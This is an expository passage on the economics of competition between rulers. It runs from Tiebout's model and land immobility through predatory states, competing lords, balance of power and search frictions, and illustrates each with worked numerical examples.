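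As Wildasin points out, Tiebout did not prove that this leads to an efficient result, but later economists built models in which it does. Wilson's *Theories of Tax Competition* describes a common version. Landowners control each town's government and try to make their land as valuable as possible by attracting residents. There are so many towns that none can affect how well off residents could be elsewhere. Each town charges a fixed tax per head, and competition pushes that tax down to the cost of serving one more resident. The two lords reached the same result when they both asked for 15.

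In *The Power to Tax* (1980), Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan assumed that a government wants as much revenue as it can get and that elections do little to stop it. They argued that a constitution could restrain such a government by splitting the power to tax among many local governments and letting people move freely between them. If they were right, governments should take less in total where taxing is more decentralised. Wallace Oates tested this across countries and American states in *Searching for Leviathan* (1985) and found no strong relationship. His result counts against the theory, but not decisively, because voters who want a large government may also differ from other voters in how much they want to decentralise it.

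*Absurdities of the Tiebout Model*, a critical essay, notes that Tiebout's theory is appealing because it resembles a competitive market, with many residents, many localities and easy movement between them. In *The Implications of Competition among Jurisdictions* (1981), Dennis Epple and Allan Zelenitz had already made a deeper objection that applies even if all these conditions hold.

### People can move but land cannot

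Epple and Zelenitz modeled towns with fixed borders, whose governments tax property and keep whatever they do not spend on services. Residents can move between towns at no cost. Competition limits what the governments can take, but they still keep a surplus however many towns there are, because residents who leave cannot take the land with them.

Suppose 30 of the family's 100 comes from land it owns in the first valley, and 70 from its own work and skill. If the family moves next door, it can rent equally good land for 30, the amount the land adds to its harvest. After paying the second lord his 15, it has 55 left. The first lord can therefore take up to 45 before the family gains by leaving. Of this, 15 covers his costs and 30 is the entire yield of the family's land. Having more valleys to choose from would not lower this limit, because the family would have to give up its land to move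 to any of them.

Selling the land before leaving doesn't help either. At an interest rate of 5%, land that yields 30 a year is worth 600. If the lord announces that he will take 15 a year, a buyer will pay only 300, since the remaining 15 is a 5% return on that price. If he announces that he will take all 30, nobody will pay anything. Whoever owns the land when the news comes out bears the whole loss, whether he stays or sells. Someone who buys it afterwards loses nothing, because the lower price compensates him for the tax.

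House prices respond in this way. Oates showed in 1969 that they reflect both local property taxes and school spending, and Wildasin finds the many similar studies since then convincing. He also reports an estimate that land's share of the value of American homes rose from 30% in 1982 to 45% in 2005, so the problem is not confined to farming societies. Existing houses add to the problem for a while, since their owners cannot move them. But if a government taxes houses too heavily, people stop building new ones, so it has a reason to limit the tax. It has no such reason to limit a tax on land alone, because the land remains however heavily it is taxed.

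The objection matters less for people who own no land. If the family in the example is a tenant, it keeps 55 whether the 30 goes to a landlord or to the lord of the valley. Competition then protects what the family earns by its own work, and the landlord bears the loss if the lord takes the 30. Landowners need some other protection, so Epple and Zelenitz concluded in their paper, subtitled "Does Tiebout Need Politics?", that Tiebout's theory does need politics. Wilson describes a version of the theory that avoids the problem by putting the landowners in charge of the government.

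### Europe's many states

Some economic historians believe competition for people helps explain why Europe became rich. Europe was divided among many states for most of the last thousand years, while a single ruler often governed China, most of India or the Ottoman lands. Douglass North argued in *Structure and Change in Economic History* (1981) that a ruler can take less from his subjects when they could easily switch to a neighbouring state or a rival at home. Eric Jones made a similar argument in *The European Miracle* (1981). He later wrote that badly treated Europeans could "slip away over a frontier into a more tolerant country", which merchants inside the great Asian empires could hardly do.

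Karayalcin (2008), in *Divided We Stand, United We Fall*, turned this argument into a model of economic growth, which a 2005 working paper of the same title describes in detail. A ruler taxes all income at one rate, spends part of the revenue on services that make his subjects more productive, and consumes the rest. In an empire, where nobody can leave, the working paper's standard numbers have the emperor taking 38% of output, spending about 33% of output on services and consuming nearly 5%. In a system of states with free movement, subjects go wherever growth is fastest because they are best off there. This forces every ruler to set the tax at one-third and spend all the revenue on services.

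So in this example the emperor already provides as many services, relative to output, as the competing rulers do, and competition removes only his own consumption. His subjects gain more from this when he is impatient. If he discounts the future at 6% a year instead of 3%, he takes 43% of output and consumes about 10%, and competition would still bring his own consumption to zero. Karayalcin adds that competition can do this even if rulers can't commit to future tax rates.

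But the subjects in the model take all their capital with them when they move, so the objection about land applies fully. Land was the main form of wealth in medieval Europe, and a landowner who fled across a border left most of his wealth behind. The argument better fits merchants, craftsmen, and peasants who worked other people's land.

Karayalcin collects a good deal of evidence that such people moved and that lords tried to attract them. In 1106, the Archbishop of Bremen contracted with Dutch peasants to settle the marshes along the Weser. Lords who wanted settlers there and further east offered them low rents, farms their children could inherit, and village courts. Catherine the Great later offered newcomers to Russia farms free of dues for thirty years, along with self-government and freedom of religion. Between 1570 and 1620, French immigrants and their descendants made up 10% to 20%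 of the men in Catalonia.

After the Black Death killed much of England's population and left land empty, landlords took in one another's runaway tenants and competed over rents. Laws capped wages, but employers often paid more and were seldom fined for it. This is good evidence that landlords and employers undercut one another. Because these landlords all had the same king, it also shows that people can benefit from competition between those who take from them without a continent of independent states.

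The same paper supports the claim that Europeans lost less to their rulers by citing estimates that the Ottoman authorities took between a third and a half of Egypt's income in the sixteenth century, while the English government took about 3% of national product in the late seventeenth. But the Dutch government took about a quarter, roughly as much as the rulers of Mughal India.

The comparison with China fits the theory least well. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) reports that in 1750, tax revenue per person was 27% of the cost of a bare subsistence diet and other basic goods in Europe, but only 6% in China. The paper attributes the gap partly to the many armies that divided Europe had to maintain. European taxes were lower before 1700, but feudal dues and church tithes made up some of the difference.

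Tax revenue is an imperfect measure of predation in both places. Karayalcin cites evidence that Chinese officials illegally took much more than the legal tax, and that the elite of the rich Yangzi delta collected 30% to 40% of the harvest, mostly as rent. In Europe, some of the tax paid for defence that people needed. If the two lords in the example feared each other enough to spend 35 on each family instead of 15, they would stop undercutting each other at 35. The families would pay more than before, although neither lord would have anything left for himself. High European taxes are therefore consistent with the claim that competition restrained rulers, but not with the simpler claim that it made government cheap.

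Looking at changes within a single empire avoids some of these problems. Karayalcin notes that the early Ottoman state taxed more lightly than the Balkan and Middle Eastern neighbours it went on to conquer, and that taxes in Mughal India rose after the empire had consolidated its territory. We would expect both if competition had been holding taxes down. But a new conqueror may also tax lightly because he fears a revolt, then raise taxes as he becomes more secure.

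Division may also have helped Europe in ways unrelated to people leaving. Ko and colleagues argue that China's population grew faster than Europe's in peacetime but suffered worse collapses, because one invasion could bring down the whole country's government. China lost about a third of its population during the Mongol conquest. Europe's many states were less likely to all collapse at once, so skills and knowledge could build up with fewer interruptions. Other historians give more weight to cheap coal, or to land and silver from the Americas.

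Better government also spread partly because borders moved, often through war, which put people under a different state without their having to move. Schönholzer and Weese (2022), in *Creative Destruction in the European State System*, found evidence for this using maps of every border change in Europe between 1000 and 1850. Cities that passed to another state and then went back temporarily lost about 11% of their population, while those that stayed with the new state grew by a similar amount and kept the gain. On average, cities passed to states under which cities tended to grow more.

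This evidence makes it plausible that rival rulers treated mobile Europeans better than a single ruler would have. It gives much less support to the idea that this explains Europe's wealth.

### When only the rich can move

In the models so far, everyone has the same ability to leave. Silve (2015), in *Democratic spillovers*, looks at a country whose elite sets the taxes, shares the revenue and also produces goods of its own. If ordinary people can take their work abroad, the elite has to lower taxes to keep them. If only the elite can move its assets abroad, it raises taxes on everyone else.

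This happens because an elite that pays its own taxes has a reason to keep them low. In the earlier tax example, output was 100(1 − t). If the elite produces a fifth of it, the elite wants to maximise tax revenue plus what it keeps of its own output, 100t(1 − t) + 20(1 − t)², and sets a rate of 37.5%. If it then moves its own production out of the country, it cares only about the revenue from everyone else, 80t(1 − t), and raises the rate to 50%. The amount ordinary people keep falls from 31.25 to 20.

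Silve uses this reasoning to explain why mobile capital seems to have had opposite political effects in different places. In seventeenth-century England, Parliament represented owners of mobile wealth and won power from the king. In Latin America in the late twentieth century, wealthy people expected representative bodies to act for the poor, so they sought informal ties with the government. They got lower taxes on capital and better protection for property, and autocratic regimes grew stronger. Silve also argues that well-run democracies can unintentionally make matters worse in badly run countries by giving those countries' elites a safe place to keep their money.

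How readily high earners move in response to taxes depends on who they are. Economists measure this response with an elasticity, the percentage by which the number of residents rises when the share of income they keep rises by 1%. If people respond only by moving, a government gets the most revenue from a group with elasticity *a* by setting a tax rate of 1/(1 + a), the same formula that applied when producers responded to taxes by producing less.

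In 1991, Denmark introduced a low flat tax for newly arrived foreigners with high salaries. Henrik Kleven and colleagues, in *Migration and Wage Effects of Taxing Top Earners* (2014), found that the tax doubled the number of these foreigners relative to those who earned slightly too little to qualify. The elasticity of migration was between 1.5 and 2, which implies a revenue-maximising tax rate of 33% to 40%. In an earlier study of professional footballers in Europe, Kleven, Camille Landais and Emmanuel Saez estimated an elasticity of about 1 for foreign players but only 0.15 for players in their home country. A government could therefore tax home players at up to 87% before departures reduced its revenue, compared with 50% for foreign players.

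Most high earners live in their home country, and a tax increase seems to drive away few of them. California raised its top income tax rates by up to 3 percentage points in 2012. Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu, in *Behavioral Responses to State Income Taxation of High Earners* (2024), found that about 0.8% of the taxpayers in the new top bracket left the state in response. The state lost much of the revenue it might have expected, but mostly because those who stayed reported less income. The threat of departure therefore limits taxes on foreigners who move easily much more than it limits taxes on a country's own rich residents.

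### When competition starves public goods

Many of the highly paid foreigners Denmark gained would otherwise have paid tax in other countries, which lost that revenue. If every country introduced the same scheme, few people would have a reason to move, and all the governments would collect less. Whether this is good depends on how they would have used the money. Brennan and Buchanan expected governments to waste it, but Wilson surveys models in which governments want only to serve their residents and competition still leaves those residents worse off.

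In the standard model, a town pays for its public goods by taxing the mills and machines that investors build there. Suppose that the town wants to build a school for 100. The higher tax drives some mills to the next town, and the revenue from the existing tax falls. The general rule is that a public good is worth building only if its benefit is at least

cost ÷ (1 − τε)

where τ is the tax as a share of what investors pay in total for the use of capital, and ε is the elasticity of investment with respect to that total. If τ is 0.2 and ε is 1, a school that costs 100 must bring benefits of at least 125. The town will therefore refuse a school worth 110, because the revenue lost with the departing mills raises the school's full cost to the town to 125.

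Mills that leave raise revenue in the next town, but the first town ignores this gain because it cares only about its own residents. The next town reasons the same way, so neither builds a school. If both had raised the tax, the mills would have had no reason to move, and each town would have had a school worth more than it cost.

Competition is less likely to undermine public goods when the people who pay for them also want them. If a lord spends 10 per family on a dyke that adds 25 to each harvest, he can take 25 instead of 15 and still attract families from a rival who has no dyke. The risk is greater when the payers get little in return, as with the mill owners and the school, or when a rich town supports its poor. George Stigler pointed out in 1957 that such a town will tend to lose its rich residents and attract more poor ones. He concluded that national governments should be responsible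 for redistribution.

Property taxes cause a related problem even when people pay for services they use themselves. Calabrese, Epple and Romano found that poorer households crowd into richer towns and live in small homes, so they pay little tax for the services they receive. Because of this, a single central government is often more efficient in their model than competing towns. Two towns could also build their schools by agreeing not to undercut each other's taxes, but the same kind of agreement would let the two lords raise their take back to 60.

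## When powerful agents fight over people who cannot move

The two lords in the running example undercut each other because families could walk into the next valley. If families cannot move, a lord gains nothing by asking for less. He can get more families only by seizing them and their land from his neighbour, so he spends his money on soldiers. This *competition by force* can leave the families no better off than they would be with no lords.

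*The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006; final version published 2012) models this rivalry. The model starts with a country without a government and adds one kind of armed man at a time: bandits, then a ruler's guards, then the warriors of competing lords.

### Peasants and bandits

Imagine a region of 1,000 people, each of whom could produce 100 units a year by farming full time. Some of them farm and the rest live by robbing the farmers. A peasant can protect part of his harvest, for instance by hiding grain or building a stronger barn, but this takes time away from farming. If he spends a fraction x of his effort on protection, he produces 1 − x of his full output and keeps a share p(x) of it from the bandits. As a fraction of what he could produce, his payoff is

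p(x)(1 − x)

A peasant who spends nothing on protection loses everything he grows, and one who spends all his effort on it grows nothing.

In the simplest case, p(x) = x. A peasant who spends a quarter of his effort on protection produces 75 and keeps a quarter of that, or 18.75. If he spends half, he produces 50 and keeps 25. If he spends three-quarters, he produces 25 and again keeps 18.75. He does best by spending half, which gives him a quarter of his potential output.

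The bandits take the other 25 units that each peasant grows. Since anyone can switch between farming and robbery, the number of bandits adjusts until peasants and bandits end up with the same amount, which happens at one bandit per peasant. Half the population are therefore bandits, and the 500 peasants produce 25,000 units, a quarter of the 100,000 that the region could produce. The region loses 50,000 because the bandits do not farm and another 25,000 because the peasants spend half their effort on protection.

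Peasants could do better by defending themselves together, since one watchtower can warn a whole village. In an example from Konrad and Skaperdas, a group whose members each put a quarter of their effort into common defence gives every member as much protection as he would get by spending half his effort defending himself alone. If each member also spent an eighth of his effort on protecting his own barn, he would produce 62.5 and keep five-eighths of it, or about 39. But a member of a group of ten gets only a tenth of the benefit from the effort he contributes. If everyone contributes only as much as serves his own interest, common defence almost disappears and each member ends up with about 27.

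### A single ruler

A ruler can overcome this problem by hiring guards and making the peasants pay for them. But guards who can keep bandits out of a barn can also empty it themselves. *Proprietary Public Finance* (Skaperdas 2011) contrasts this with hiring a security firm in a modern state, where the customer need not fear the guards because he can sue their employer. Since nobody can sue the ruler, the peasants expect him to take whatever he can even if he promises a low tax, so they keep protecting their harvest, but now from the ruler.

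Suppose peasants can keep from the ruler exactly what they could keep from bandits on their own. Each peasant still spends half his effort on protection, produces 50 and keeps 25. The ruler hires one guard for every four peasants, which is enough, together with the peasants' own efforts, to keep the bandits out. With 800 peasants and 200 guards, the region's output rises from 25,000 to 40,000. The ruler collects 25 from each peasant, or 20,000 in all. He has to pay 5,000 to the guards, who each get the 25 they could earn by farming, and he keeps 15,000.

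His profit equals the increase in output, so the peasants are no better off than they were among the bandits. Olson's settled bandit left his subjects better off than roving bandits did, but only because the subjects trusted his tax rate enough to plant more.

An organised ruler can probably take from peasants more easily than scattered bandits can. Suppose that a peasant who spends a share x of his effort on protection can keep only a share x² of his output from the ruler. His payoff is then x²(1 − x), which is highest when he spends two-thirds of his effort on protection. He produces about 33 of a possible 100 units and keeps four-ninths of them, so his payoff falls from 25 units to about 15. Keeping the bandits out now takes fewer guards, which leaves 900 people to farm, but total output drops to 30,000 because each farmer spends only a third of his effort farming.

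The ruler gains little from his greater power. His profit rises from 15,000 to about 15,200, while everyone else together loses about 10,200. Skaperdas points out that the ruler still would not bind himself to the lower rate, even if he could.

Output can even fall below its level under anarchy. Suppose this ruler also needs 200 elite soldiers to collect tribute and keep watch over the guards. That leaves only 720 people to farm, and they produce 24,000, which is 1,000 less than the region produced without a government. Konrad and Skaperdas offer this as a counterexample to McGuire and Olson's more favourable view of settled rulers.

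### Competing lords

A profit of 15,000 attracts rivals, and Konrad and Skaperdas let anyone in the population become a lord. Each lord hires guards as the single ruler did, but he also needs warriors to take peasants from other lords and keep his own. In the simplest version, a lord with a third of all the warriors controls a third of the peasants. The lords don't have to fight, since they can divide the land in proportion to their armed strength. The model therefore includes no burned villages or dead soldiers, only the farm work lost when people carry weapons instead.

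Suppose two lords have 50 warriors each, and the other 900 people are 720 peasants and 180 guards. Each lord rules 360 peasants. A peasant pays 25 a year in tribute and needs a quarter of a guard, which costs 6.25, so he is worth 18.75 a year to his lord. If the first lord hires 50 more warriors, he has two-thirds of all the warriors and takes 120 peasants from his rival. If we ignore the farm work lost to recruitment, he gains 2,250 a year from the new peasants and pays his new warriors 1,250.

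His rival then also hires 50 more warriors and wins back the lost land. Each lord again has half the land, but there are now 100 more warriors in total. Each lord has 320 peasants instead of 360, and his profit has fallen from 5,500 to 3,500. Neither can safely dismiss his new warriors unless the other does the same.

More lords enter as long as ruling pays better than farming, and each new lord increases the total number of warriors and reduces the number of peasants. In Skaperdas's example, where becoming a lord costs nothing, half the population ends up farming, an eighth serving as guards and three-eighths as warriors.

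| | Peasants | Bandits | Guards | Warriors | Total output | Each peasant keeps | Rulers' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchy | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 25,000 | 25 | 0 |
| One ruler | 800 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 40,000 | 25 | 15,000 |
| One ruler, better at taking than bandits | 900 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 30,000 | 15 | 15,200 |
| Competing lords | 500 | 0 | 125 | 375 | 25,000 | 25 | 0 |

Output returns to its level under anarchy because every peasant, guard and warrior gets 25 and new lords keep arriving until no profit is left. Total output must then equal what the 1,000 people receive, which is 1,000 × 25 = 25,000. Organised defence had added 15,000 to output by getting rid of the bandits, but the lords use up all of that gain defending against one another. Konrad and Skaperdas call this a "tragedy of coercion".

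If the competing lords are also better than bandits at taking from peasants, everyone gets about 15 and output is only about 15,000 by the same accounting. If becoming a lord takes a lot of resources, fewer people try, and output stays above the level of anarchy. But the lords already in power keep the extra output, and a peasant still gets no more than he could defend by himself.

When families could move, adding a second lord led to undercutting, which raised what each family kept from 40 to 85. Here the number of lords makes no difference to what a peasant keeps, because a lord who wants more peasants has no reason to treat them better.

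### Why neither side can easily get out

A village that tried to govern itself and pay no lord would have to defend its land against all the lords nearby. In Konrad and Skaperdas's example, each villager would have to spend half their time as a warrior if there were two lords, and three-quarters if there were four. Even with only two lords, a villager in a group of ten would get less than 10 units, compared with 25 under a lord. Konrad and Skaperdas found no example in which such a village did as well as its neighbours, though they do not claim that this is impossible. Skaperdas suggests that the late medieval Italian city-states managed it because trade and manufacturing made them rich enough to pay for their own defence.

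The lords would also gain if they all dismissed the same share of their warriors. People who deal with one another year after year can often keep such a bargain, because anyone who breaks it can expect the others to retaliate. Skaperdas doubts that this works well among lords, because a lord who wins a war has more tribute with which to fight the next, and the loser may not survive to retaliate.

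Patience makes this problem worse, although it restrained Olson's settled bandit. A lord who cares more about the future has more reason to fight, because a captured peasant is worth more to him. Each captured peasant brings in 18.75 a year after the cost of guarding him. That makes him worth about 188 to a lord who values each year's income at 0.9 of the previous year's, but only about 38 to one who values it at half.

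Skaperdas describes how the leading clans of late medieval Genoa, after decades of fighting, agreed to hire an outsider each year to keep order. This official, the *podestà*, had too little power to ally himself effectively with one clan against the others, and the arrangement seems to have worked for several decades. But peace among lords would not by itself help the peasants in the model. The lords would spend less on warriors and keep the savings, because what a peasant keeps depends only on how well he can resist his own lord.

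### If peasants could move

The result depends on the assumptions that peasants have nowhere better to go and that lords cannot credibly promise to take less. Konrad and Skaperdas mention that a peasant might flee to the woods, but they assume that life there is no better than life under a lord. If life in the woods were worth 30 to a peasant, each lord would have to leave each of his peasants at least 30, however many soldiers he had.

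Suppose instead that peasants could move freely between lords, so that the lords undercut each other as they did in the two valleys. If this removed the lords' profits and all the warriors went back to farming or guard duty, the region would again have 800 peasants and 200 guards. Total output would be 40,000, or 40 per person, compared with 25 when lords competed by force. Peasants who feared their lord less could also spend more time farming, which would raise output further.

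Free movement would also make conquest less profitable, because a conqueror gets no tribute from villagers who leave for a gentler lord, only their land. The land may still be worth fighting for if it has rich soil or a silver mine. Lords may also use their warriors to stop people from leaving, which Konrad and Skaperdas count among a warrior's duties.

Konrad and Skaperdas believe that competition by force has been far more common in history than competition for people who can move. They write that from Mesopotamia and China to feudal Europe, serfs could not leave the land and free peasants had few alternatives. They do not test this broad reading of history. The German lords who attracted Dutch settlers with low rents are an exception, as are the English landlords who took in one another's tenants after the Black Death.

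*State-Building in Historical Perspective* (Boix, 2010) summarises work by the political scientist Jeffrey Herbst suggesting that rulers do not always court people, even where land is plentiful and people are scarce. Much of Africa south of the Sahara was thinly populated before colonial rule, and rulers there specialised in capturing people rather than land. Scarcity makes people more valuable to a ruler, but he has to offer them good terms only if he cannot seize them.

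In Skaperdas's model, fewer lords can survive when each extra warrior wins more territory, because they all hire more warriors and their profits shrink. He suggests that the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman legion had this effect. Europe had about 200 states, principalities and city-states in 1450 and about 25 by 1830, according to figures from Charles Tilly that Boix reports. Tilly thought the cannon started this decline by forcing rulers to pay for larger armies. The decline fits the model, though many other theories would predict it too. Boix notes that theories in which states grow out of predation have had little empirical testing.

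### Can a predatory state be worse than bandits?

Moselle and Polak (2001), in *A Model of a Predatory State*, reached a similarly bleak conclusion. A state whose ruler taxes for his own benefit can leave both output and popular welfare lower than they would be under anarchy or organised banditry. It provides the public goods that increase its revenue, so providing them does not prove that it helps its subjects. Some of these goods can even make people worse off once the ruler has adjusted his taxes.

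A small change to the earlier tax example shows how this can happen. In that example, the ruler's best rate was 50%, which left the producers 25. Suppose he digs a canal that would raise untaxed output from 100 to 120. Irrigated fields need constant care, so farmers can no longer cut back as easily when he taxes them, and output at a tax rate of t becomes 120 times the square root of (1 − t). The ruler's best rate is now two-thirds. Output rises from 50 to about 69 and his revenue from 25 to 46, but the producers keep only 23, less than the 25 they kept before the canal.

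Moselle and Polak also found that a weak state still emerging from banditry can do harm, and that a corrupt state that makes side deals with bandits is especially bad. They argue that poverty may cause statelessness rather than the reverse, which makes sense if poor people have too little to be worth taxing. In an earlier version of the paper, Moselle and Polak (1997) found that competition between the state and organised crime typically made ordinary people worse off and returned banditry almost to its level under anarchy, much as competition among lords did. The 1997 paper also let people form expectations about the taxes of a long-reigning king, but this did little to improve the outlook. This challenges Olson, who relied on long reigns to restrain rulers.

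Grossman, in *Make us a king*, came to the opposite conclusion about having a ruler at all. If predators are effective enough, everyone, including the potential predators, gains from a king who can make people contribute to protecting what producers own. This is true even though the king cares only about the consumption of a ruling elite.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A king is worth more to his subjects when life without him is very bad, and less when he can take from them more easily than bandits could. Konrad and Skaperdas accept that peasants would be better off under a ruler who was less able than bandits to take from them, but they could not think of circumstances in which a ruler would be less able. Their doubt seems reasonable if only his subjects' ability to hide grain restrains a ruler, but less convincing where custom, a council of nobles or the risk of revolt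 limits what he can take.

### When the weak can tip the balance

In Konrad and Skaperdas's model, self-governing villages have no allies. A village that could form an alliance might do much better, because two powerful rivals may be so evenly matched that even a weak ally would decide which of them won. Each rival would then have a selfish reason to stop the other from absorbing the village, even if the villagers could not leave.

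*A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) develops this idea for relations between states. It assumes that national leaders want more resources but also want their countries to survive. In the model, a group of states can defeat the others if it has more than half of the total strength. A state is *essential* if at least one group would win with its help and lose without it.

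Suppose three states, A, B and C, have strengths of 130, 120 and 50. The total is 300, so it takes more than 150 to win, which any two states have together but none has alone. C is by far the weakest, yet A and B each need it to defeat the other. If A absorbed C, it would have 180 and could conquer B. So B has to defend C for its own safety, and together they have 170, which is enough to stop A. For the same reason, A has to defend C against B.

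A and B could still agree to divide C between them. But if they split it equally, A would have 155 and could go on to conquer B. The only safe division gives A 20 and B 30, so that each ends up with 150. C can try to prevent this by offering A 20. A would then have 150 without fighting, and B and C together would also have 150, so neither side could defeat the other. A would have no reason to join B in a later attack on C, since any further gain would take A above 150 and put B in danger.

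C survives in this case but is 20 poorer. *The Balance of Power* (1989), by Ordeshook, Niou and Rose, distinguishes two kinds of stability. A system has *system stability* when no state faces the loss of its sovereignty. It has *resource stability*, which is more demanding, when the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies do better than others. A weak state that is essential can keep its independence and still lose some of its wealth.

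Now suppose that four states have strengths of 120, 100, 75 and 5. Any two of the three larger states can win together, with or without the smallest. None of the three can win with only the smallest as an ally, since even the strongest would then have only 125. The smallest state never changes an outcome, so it is *inessential*. If the strongest state absorbs it, the other two still have 175 between them and are in no greater danger than before, so they have no reason to go to war over it.

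A weak state's safety depends on how strength is distributed among the others, so it can lose that safety without becoming any weaker. If three states have strengths of 148, 147 and 5, either of the large states could win with the support of the smallest, so each would have to prevent the other from absorbing it. But even a state with a fifth of the total strength can be inessential. If three states have 80 each and a fourth has 60, any two of the larger states can win without the fourth, while the fourth and one larger state together have only 140 of the 300.

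Growth is one way this can happen. If A's strength rose by a third in the first example, from 130 to 173, it could defeat B and C together. B and C might attack A before it grew that strong, which is one reason the 1989 book covers preventive war as well as economic growth.

C must also be free to change sides. If A has a garrison in C's capital, B cannot count on C's help, and A in effect has 180 already. Geography can also keep C from switching, since B cannot protect C if B's army cannot cross the mountains in time. And if A and B trust each other enough to agree on a division and keep to it, C's ability to tip the balance no longer protects it. Russia, Prussia and Austria, for example, divided Poland in stages in the late eighteenth century and took the last of it in 1795.

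Historical studies have not settled how well a balance of power works. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) describes a long dispute over whether war is less likely when power is evenly distributed or when one side is much stronger. Siverson and Tennefoss found that an even distribution was more stable, while Kim and Moul found the opposite. But these studies are only indirect evidence of whether weak states survive, because if B goes to war to save C, the balance has failed to keep the peace but still protected C.

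The disappearance of most of Europe's small states is also hard to interpret. It shows that many had no reliable protection, but Niou and Ordeshook would expect inessential states to disappear. A better test would be whether the surviving states were the ones whose support could have decided a war. China is a clearer warning, because one of its Warring States ended up ruling all the others. According to Boix, the political scientist Victoria Hui attributes Europe's continued division and China's unification to differences in diplomatic and military strategy, and in how quickly the returns from further conquest declined. If she is right, rivals can fail to combine in time even when their survival depends on it.

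A balance of power also does more for a weak state's ruler than for the people he taxes. If C's ruler gives A 20 units to stay independent, he will probably collect them from his own farmers. If those farmers cannot leave, they may keep no more under him than they would under A.

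## How the cost of leaving weakens the protection

The families in the two valleys could move without losing anything, while the peasants under competing lords could not move at all. Most people can leave but lose something by doing so. How much this weakens their protection depends partly on the size of the loss, but more on whether they can find out beforehand what they would face elsewhere.

In the two-valley example, a family makes 100 a year in either valley, could live on 40 in the hills, and costs the lord who hosts it 15. Moving to the other valley or to the hills now costs the family c a year. Suppose first that everyone knows what each lord takes and that neither lord can go back on his terms. The second lord will accept as little as 15, which would leave a family that moved with 85 − c. The first lord can therefore take 15 + c. If moving costs 10, he takes 25, of which 15 pays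 for guards, bridges and the mill, and 10 is predation. The family keeps 75, compared with 30 if the hills were its only alternative, so competition still prevents most of the predation.

### When people cannot see the terms elsewhere

Now suppose a family can learn what the second lord takes only by moving to his valley. Competition then gives families almost no protection. Diamond (1971) made the same argument about shops in *A Model of Price Adjustment*.

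Suppose moving costs only 1 and both lords begin by taking 15. If the first lord raises his take to 15.9, his families could save 0.9 by moving next door, but the move would cost them 1, so they stay. The second lord can do the same. Once families expect both lords to take 15.9, either lord can raise his take to 16.8 without losing families, because moving would again save them only 0.9. After about fifty such steps the take reaches 61, which leaves a family 39. It stops there because a family that went to the hills would also have 39 after the cost of moving.

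A lord no longer gains by undercutting his neighbor, because the neighbor's families would not learn of the lower take. The same would be true with three lords or thirty. Lords who think ahead can take 61 at once instead of raising their take in steps, since at any lower common level each would gain by taking a little more.

| Cost of moving | Take if terms are known | Take if terms are hidden |
|---|---|---|
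| 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 16 | 61 |
| 10 | 25 | 70 |
| 20 | 35 | 80 |
| 40 | 55 | 100 |

Hidden terms do no harm when moving is free, because a family can try every valley in turn. The first small cost causes the jump in the take from 15 to 61, and each further unit of cost adds one unit to the take in both columns.

In Diamond's own model, a buyer visits one shop in each period, sees its price on entering, and either buys or tries another shop in the next period. A buyer who expects a price of 10 everywhere will pay slightly more than 10 in the shop he is in to avoid another trip. Shops charge him that much, and later buyers arrive expecting it. Diamond proved that within a finite time the price reaches the level a monopolist would choose and stays there. Extra shops only divide the same customers into smaller groups. If opening a shop costs money, new ones keep opening until none makes more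 than a normal return, even though buyers still pay the monopoly price.

Anderson and Renault (2016) also point out in *Firm pricing with consumer search* that, oddly for a model of search, no consumer ever searches a second time, because all consumers correctly expect the same price everywhere.

The lords also lose, because they miss out on families they could have attracted from the hills. A hill family knows that once it has paid 1 to reach the valley, the lord could take 61, leaving it with 38 instead of the 40 it has now, so it stays in the hills. The family could be much more productive in the valley, and any take between 15 and 59 would leave both sides at least as well off as before. But the lord cannot attract the family unless it can trust him, before it sets out, to take no more than 59.

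### What brings the take back down

A lord who could announce a take of 40 and be held to it would soon fill his valley. The other lord would have to respond with a lower take, and the two would end up at 15 + c. Written terms, such as the contract the Archbishop of Bremen made with his Dutch settlers, are therefore very valuable to people who cannot inspect a place in advance. Even vague terms may help. *Competitive Prices in Markets with Search and Information Frictions* (Adam, 2001) studies buyers who can see the spread of prices in each of several groups of sellers, but not what any one seller charges, and so can at least choose the better group. Similarly, a family might know that lords in the northern valleys generally take less without knowing much about any particular lord.

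Lords also take less if some people can compare them freely. Anderson and Renault describe a model by the economist Hal Varian in which some buyers see every price and the rest see only one. Suppose two lords share 100 families. Twenty, perhaps pedlars, know what both lords take and can move for nothing. The other 80 find it too hard to check what the other lord takes, though they can reach the hills freely, so either lord could take 60 from his half of them.

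Each lord can count on 40 × 45 = 1,800 a year after costs by taking 60 and forgetting about the pedlars. If he takes 45 and wins all the pedlars, he gets 60 × 30, which is also 1,800. He will therefore never go below 45. He cannot settle on any one figure either, because a rival who could predict it would ask for slightly less. Both lords keep changing their take unpredictably between 45 and 60, and the pedlars go wherever it is lower at the time. The model's formula gives these averages:

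| Lords | Families who can compare | Average take from them | Average take from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 100 | – | 60 |
| 2 | 20 of 100 | 49 | 51 |
| 2 | 60 of 100 | 31 | 36 |
| 4 | 60 of 100 | 27 | 41 |

People who can compare lords protect those who can't, as long as each lord has to demand the same amount from everyone. If a lord can recognise a pedlar and offer him a private discount, this protection disappears. The last row shows that having more takers doesn't necessarily protect people better. With four lords instead of two, each is less likely to be the one demanding the least, so each relies more on the families who cannot compare, and so the pedlars gain from the extra lords while everybody else loses.

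People may also look for a new place for reasons other than how much their lord takes. If one valley suits shepherds and another suits fishermen, some families will look for the right place even if they expect every lord to take the same amount, and a lord who takes too much will lose some of them. Anderson and Renault report that greater variety lowers prices at first because it leads people to search. Beyond a certain point, more variety raises prices again, because a shepherd who has found good pasture will let his lord take a lot before he leaves to become a fisherman.

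Reputation restores only part of the protection. Diamond considered shops that slowly lose customers if they have a record of high prices, and he expected the price to settle between the competitive and monopoly levels. A lord has a reason to protect his name only if he makes some profit on his families. If he takes exactly 15, he earns nothing from them after costs, so he loses nothing if a bad name drives them away in later years.

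### Wrong beliefs about life elsewhere

This argument assumes that families correctly guess what other lords take, but real people often misjudge their alternatives. In *Worker Beliefs about Outside Options* (2024), Simon Jäger, Christopher Roth, Nina Roussille and Benjamin Schoefer asked German workers what they would expect to earn with another employer, and compared the answers with estimates of what they would actually earn. The workers' guesses were close to their current pay. Those who would have earned 10% more elsewhere expected only 1% more, and the error was especially large among workers at low-paying firms.

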